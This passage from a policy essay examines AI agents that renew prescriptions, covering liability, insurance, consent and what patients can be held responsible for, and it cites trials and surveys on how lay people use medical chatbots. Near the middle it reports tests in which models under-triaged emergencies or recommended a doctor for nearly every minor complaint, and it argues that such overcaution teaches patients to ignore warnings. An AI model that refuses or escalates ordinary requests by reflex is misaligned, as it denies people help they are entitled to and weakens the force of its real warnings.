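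In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would combine strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI with compulsory insurance. Compensation for death or injury would have been capped at €2 million. The proposal did not become law. Compulsory insurance would protect patients if a young company went bankrupt, and firms with good safety records would pay lower premiums once insurers had enough data to judge them.

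The premiums could be high relative to the price of the service. If an average claim costs $200,000 and the agent causes one successful claim in every 10,000 renewals, claims cost $20 per renewal, five times what Doctronic charges. Claims would cost less than the $4 fee only if fewer than one renewal in 50,000 led to a successful claim. By the rule of three, showing that the rate was that low would take about 150,000 renewals without a claim. The real cost may be much smaller, since most of the drugs are mild and few injured patients sue. But if paying claims would make the service unprofitable, the current price is low partly because patients bear some of the risk.

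No-fault schemes already exist for other medical injuries. New Zealand compensates patients for injuries caused by treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and in return patients mostly cannot sue for damages. The United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. If an AI agent renewed a man's apixaban prescription at the wrong dose and he had a bleed, a fund financed by a similar levy on AI renewals could pay him within months, without a dispute over the design of the software. The fund would still have to decide whether the wrong dose had caused the bleed or whether it was an ordinary side effect of the drug. It would also need to charge firms more when their agents injured more people, so that careless firms did not pay the same levy as careful ones.

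### Care that does no harm and no good

Care can also fail without injuring anyone. Suppose the man's kidneys were healthy, but an earlier doctor had mistakenly put him on 2.5 mg and the agent renewed that dose for years. He would not bleed and would be pleased with the service, but he would have less protection against a stroke than he should. He would have no injury to sue over unless he had a stroke, and then he would have to show that the full dose would probably have prevented it.

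Neither negligence law nor the European directive gives him a claim for treatment that merely failed to help. Consumer law might, if the firm had made false claims about its results. Otherwise he could ask for his money back. Doctronic's terms offer refunds to patients unhappy with a video visit, unless an insurer paid for it, but payments for renewals appear to be non-refundable. Even if he could get a $4 refund, it would not be worth much effort. Individual patients also cannot easily tell when a preventive drug is not working, because successful treatment usually means that nothing happens.

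Insurers and governments can judge this better because they see results across thousands of patients. Medicare's ACCESS model, a ten-year scheme that began in July 2026, pays organisations a regular fee to manage chronic conditions with technology. Each organisation must have a physician as clinical director, and it earns the full fee only if enough of its patients reach a target, such as lower blood pressure or less pain. If a firm treated 1,000 patients at $300 a year each, and half the fee depended on 500 of them reaching their targets, an ineffective agent could cost the firm up to $150,000 without anyone having to prove fault.

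Paying for results is an improvement on paying for each renewal, because the firm loses money when its care does nothing. But the firm answers to Medicare rather than to the patient, who gets none of the money the firm loses. Payment by results also depends on how well results are measured. If 200 of the 1,000 patients would have reached the target without treatment, Medicare would pay the firm for them too, unless it compared patients in the scheme with similar patients outside it. Firms might also prefer to recruit people who are likely to improve.

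Payment by results could make care more dangerous if it were the only incentive. An agent that raised doses of blood-pressure drugs too quickly would get more patients to the target but would also injure some of them. One serious injury among 1,000 patients would lower the success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which would hardly affect the fee. Unless the firm had to pay separately for that injury, through liability or a levy, it could earn more by being less careful.

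## What patients can be asked to take responsibility for

In the apixaban example, the imaginary jury put 20% of the fault on the man because he had not mentioned his naproxen. Whether that was fair depends on what the agent asked him. If it asked whether he took any other medicines, he might honestly have said no, since many people don't think of a supermarket painkiller as a medicine. If it asked whether he had taken ibuprofen, naproxen or aspirin in the past week and gave the common brand names, and he said no because he wanted his pills, he deserves some of the blame.

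Patients can reasonably answer for facts that they know and that someone has clearly asked about. They can't be expected to know which facts matter, because doctors train for years to learn that. The usual duties of a patient divide roughly like this:

| Duty | What a patient can fairly owe | What should stay with the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a history | Honest answers to clear questions | Choosing the questions and checking answers against records |
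| Confirming identity and drugs | Using their own account and showing the current bottle | Finding out whether another doctor has changed the dose |
| Following the plan | Taking the drug as agreed, or saying that they have stopped | Making sure they understand the plan and can afford it |
| Reporting side effects | Reporting symptoms from a short list | Contacting them to ask |
| Seeking help | Going when the agent clearly tells them to | Putting that instruction first and checking that they went |

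Patients often fail to meet even these limited duties. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that about half of patients with long-term illnesses in rich countries take their medicine as prescribed. In two online surveys of US adults that Levy and colleagues published in 2018, 61% of respondents in one and 81% in the other admitted withholding medically relevant information from a clinician. A firm can't count a rule as a safeguard if half its patients break it, though it may be entitled to blame those who do.

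An agent can also give patients a reason to lie. Under Utah's proposed questions for blood thinners, answering yes to any question sends the case to a physician. A patient with two tablets left who remembers that answering yes caused a delay last time may falsely answer no. The firm could weaken this incentive by having a physician reply the same day. But some people may tell software what they would hide from a doctor. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), by the US non-profit West Health, reports a survey it ran with the pollster Gallup in which 18% of recent users of AI for health advice said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person.

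### Work that moves to the patient

When the woman who takes lisinopril visits a clinic, a nurse measures her blood pressure. Her doctor can see her last kidney test on the screen and may notice that she keeps coughing, even if she doesn't know that any of this is relevant.

With an agent, patients take on much of the job of noticing whether a drug is working and whether it is causing side effects. Under the protocol in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the agent asks about both. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a patient can't tell whether her drug is working unless she owns a cuff and uses it properly. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, gives some people a dry cough, and a patient may buy cough syrup for months without connecting the two. A good question would name the cough, but no list of questions can cover everything a doctor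 might notice.

Patients can do demanding work if it is simple and they have the right equipment. In the Stanford insulin trial, patients reported their blood sugar to a voice assistant every day and did well. A firm that renews blood-pressure drugs could lend each patient a cuff and ask for three readings before each renewal. The readings would be more useful than the patient's answer to whether the drug works.

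### What happens when lay people consult a chatbot

Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested how well lay people manage this kind of work in a randomised trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. In one, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results:

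| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenarios directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They were less likely to identify the right condition, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, written by a GP who worked on the study.

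Part of the problem was that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, as the researchers found when they read 30 of the conversations. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different questions, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Two people described a bleed on the brain in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Gavi explains that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition, but users did not always notice or remember it.

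These people had the relevant facts on the page in front of them but did not know which ones the model needed, so it would be unfair to call them careless. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which reanalysed conversations from the trial, partly blames the models, which were poor at structuring longer conversations. A doctor would have asked the headache patient how suddenly the pain began.

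Choosing the right action matters more for safety than identifying the condition, although the gap of 60 percentage points in identification has attracted most of the attention. The gap in choosing the right action was only 12 points, and the models did badly even alone. The comparison may also overstate how well the models perform alone, since people experienced with them probably wrote the queries for the tests without participants, according to an expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The participants were also not ill. Someone with a real headache knows details that no scenario includes and has more reason to read the answer carefully, but may be frightened or in pain.

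All three models are now old. The Gavi article says studies of newer ones suggest the same problems remain, but this is only partly right. Two tests found faults in newer models, but neither involved lay users, so they don't show whether people still struggle to use them. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites one in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool, under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. That test made the tool choose from fixed options without asking questions first, so the tool may do better in ordinary use. The other test included GPT-5 and used 13 cases suitable for self-treatment. Most of the models always recommended seeing a doctor, according to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*.

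An overcautious agent weakens the patient's duty to seek help. If it sends most people with minor complaints to a doctor, patients learn to ignore its advice, and a patient with a blood clot may ignore it too. Patients who pay for each visit will probably start ignoring the advice sooner.

Google Research's SymptomAI study is better evidence on whether software can relieve patients of some of the work, because its participants described their own symptoms. One of its five agents let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions to get more information, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. It made no significant difference whether the agent used a doctor's standard questions or chose its own. An agent that leads the interview, as Doctronic's does, should therefore avoid some of the problems seen in the Oxford trial.

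The study has important gaps. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis that the researchers could compare with the agent's. About 40,000 people had enrolled, so roughly two-thirds never finished a conversation. Many of them may have had no symptoms to report, but some probably found it too much trouble. The study also did not test whether users notice and follow good advice, because the researchers scored only the agent's list of possible diagnoses. A Chinese trial described in Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* should help. The researchers there plan to compare DeepSeek with a search engine in 6,360 people and record their decisions before and after they get help. The trial does not appear to have published results yet.

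### What a patient would have to agree to

Doctors must normally tell patients about a treatment's important risks and alternatives. When an agent works unsupervised, the absence of a clinician is one of those risks. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to get patients' consent, but the disclosures it lists do not include whether a physician will read the request, how often the agent is wrong or who pays for an injury.

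A more useful notice for the pilot's third phase could contain these points, in words that most adults can follow:

- No doctor will read your request before we send the prescription, and probably none will read it afterwards.
- We cannot reliably see your blood tests or hospital records. If you have been in hospital since your last prescription, tell us.
- When doctors checked our early renewals, they questioned about 9 in every 100. For about 3 of those 9, a second doctor also had doubts.
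- We do not yet know how often our renewals cause serious harm, because too few people have used the service.
- You can ask for a doctor now. The notice should state how long the wait is and what it costs.
- If our mistake injures you, you can claim compensation from us. The notice should give any limit in dollars and explain how to claim.

The third and fourth points would need updating as results came in. Some firms would dislike publishing these figures, but a firm that doesn't know its error rate is asking patients to accept a risk it has not measured.

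*Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey paper, argues that patients can make informed decisions only if they understand how an AI system generates its suggestions. This seems too strict. Few patients know how apixaban works, and knowing how a language model predicts text would not help them decide whether to trust it with their prescription. They mostly need to know how often it fails, what happens when it does, and what information it lacks.

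People also click through notices without reading them. Before the first renewal, the agent could ask the patient whether a doctor will check the prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Anyone who wrongly answered yes would get a clearer explanation or a call from a person. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and the firm could report how many people got it wrong.

### Whether consent is free when the alternative is no care

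Cost and lack of access lead some people to use AI. In the West Health survey, 32% of recent users earning under $24,000 a year said they had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Across all incomes, 16% said they could not get access to a doctor or other provider. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) reports that a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* describes the growing use of chatbots as a sign of failed access to care more than of a preference for technology.

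Consent can be valid even when the patient has no good alternative. A man with a burst appendix has little choice about surgery, but his consent is still valid. Someone with no doctor who gains access to an agent has one more option than before, and can still refuse it.

The case is different if the organisation offering the agent has taken the other options away. Suppose a clinic closes its refill line and directs everyone to an agent to save money. Its patients may all click "I agree", but the clinic has left them little choice. Brodeur and colleagues report that patients invited to chat with AMIE in Boston knew that refusing would not affect their care. A clinic or insurer that introduces an agent could make the same promise, but only if it keeps enough clinicians to honour it.

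Some terms should be unenforceable even when a patient has validly consented to them. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form that required patients to give up the right to sue a hospital for negligence before being admitted, because people who need treatment are in no position to bargain. The same reasoning applies to someone who will run out of heart pills on Friday. They can accept the risk that an agent will sometimes be wrong even when the firm has taken proper care, but regulators should not let the firm make treatment conditional on excusing its negligence.

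Agents also raise a question of fairness between patients, because a patient who has a doctor is better protected from an agent's mistakes. The doctor may notice them at the next visit. Suppose that among 1,000 people with no doctor, 20 come to serious harm each year because their prescriptions lapse. With an agent the number falls to 8, including those the agent itself injures. Among 1,000 similar people with both an agent and a doctor, it is 4. Banning the agent would mean 12 more people seriously harmed each year in the group that is already worse off. But the remaining difference between the groups is a reason to keep recruiting doctors, and a state that regards the agent as its answer to the shortage may stop trying.

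### Patients who cannot do the work

Some patients cannot carry out these duties, however clearly the agent explains them. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels*, Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) asked patients at US clinics to read the instruction to take two tablets by mouth twice daily. Among those with low literacy, 71% could repeat the instruction correctly, but only 35% could show how many tablets to take in a day. If an agent had only asked such patients whether they understood, they would usually have said yes when they did not.

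Doctronic's original formulary includes donepezil and memantine, which treat Alzheimer's disease. The agent would have to ask people with failing memories about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. Donepezil can slow the heart and cause fainting, and a patient may not remember having fainted. A daughter or husband would often answer instead, but the protocol describes no role for a carer. It requires the name on the bottle to match the user's verified identity, so a daughter would fail the check unless she signed in as her mother and answered in her name. The simplest solution would be to let patients register a carer, and to send requests for these two drugs to a clinician when no carer is registered.

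Acute illness can briefly put anyone in this position. Low blood sugar causes confusion, and a person struggling to breathe cannot type a full history. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a dizzy user who received a long, relevant reply that gave the next step only at the end. An agent should put the urgent instruction first and offer to call someone.

There is little evidence on how such patients fare with an agent. Patients in the Boston study of AMIE needed a computer, had to have English listed as their primary language, and had to actively use the clinic's online portal. The results are a poor guide to how an agent would do with an elderly immigrant who has only a phone.

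But excluding these patients would not necessarily protect them. People who have little money or education, or who speak little English, often struggle to see a doctor, and a clinician with ten minutes may explain things badly to them. An agent can repeat an explanation five times, read it aloud and switch to Spanish. It is also available at night, and in the West Health survey, 42% of recent users said they had wanted help outside normal business hours. For someone who reads poorly, an unhurried spoken conversation could be better than a printed label.

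A fair service would therefore offer help before it excluded anyone. It could provide a telephone version, let carers help and ask patients to explain the dose in their own words. Anyone who still could not use the agent should be able to reach a clinician at no extra cost. If they had to book Doctronic's $39 video visit instead of a $4 renewal, the people least able to use the agent would pay almost ten times as much.

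### What patients accept and whom they hold responsible

Surveys suggest that most Americans want to know about AI in their care and want a person to oversee it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June. Of those surveyed, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about any use of AI, and 64% wanted to be told even when it was used to order prescription refills. Some 63% wanted more say over whether providers used AI in their care, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had.

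In a Pew survey reported in October, 60% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). A November survey found patients more favorable to AI, but their comfort also depended on human oversight (Thompson, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, 2026).

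People act less cautiously than these answers suggest. A national poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, yet 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. In the West Health survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them, although only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy.

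These findings are compatible if people distinguish between AI they choose to consult and can ignore, and AI that someone else uses on them. A prescribing agent is partly both, because the patient chooses it but it then acts. None of these surveys seems to have covered the choice that matters most for the access argument, which is between an unsupervised agent and weeks without medicine. Opinions may also change with experience. Patients in the Boston study viewed AI more favourably after talking to AMIE, but they had volunteered, received $25 to $50, and knew a physician was watching.

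When researchers ask patients whom they hold responsible, patients usually name a doctor. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes one patient as saying, "There has to be a physician behind it." Participants in *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* also saw human supervision as a precondition. Most of these patients had probably never used an agent that acts alone, so they may have answered this way partly because they have only known care supervised by a doctor.

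The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would be responsible for an AI's errors. Patients did not name themselves, but they wanted to be able to question the AI's judgments and correct its mistakes. Before making a decision, an agent could show them a short list of the drugs, conditions and recent events it was relying on. If the man on apixaban had seen "No painkillers in the past week" on that list and confirmed it, the jury's 20% would be much easier to defend.
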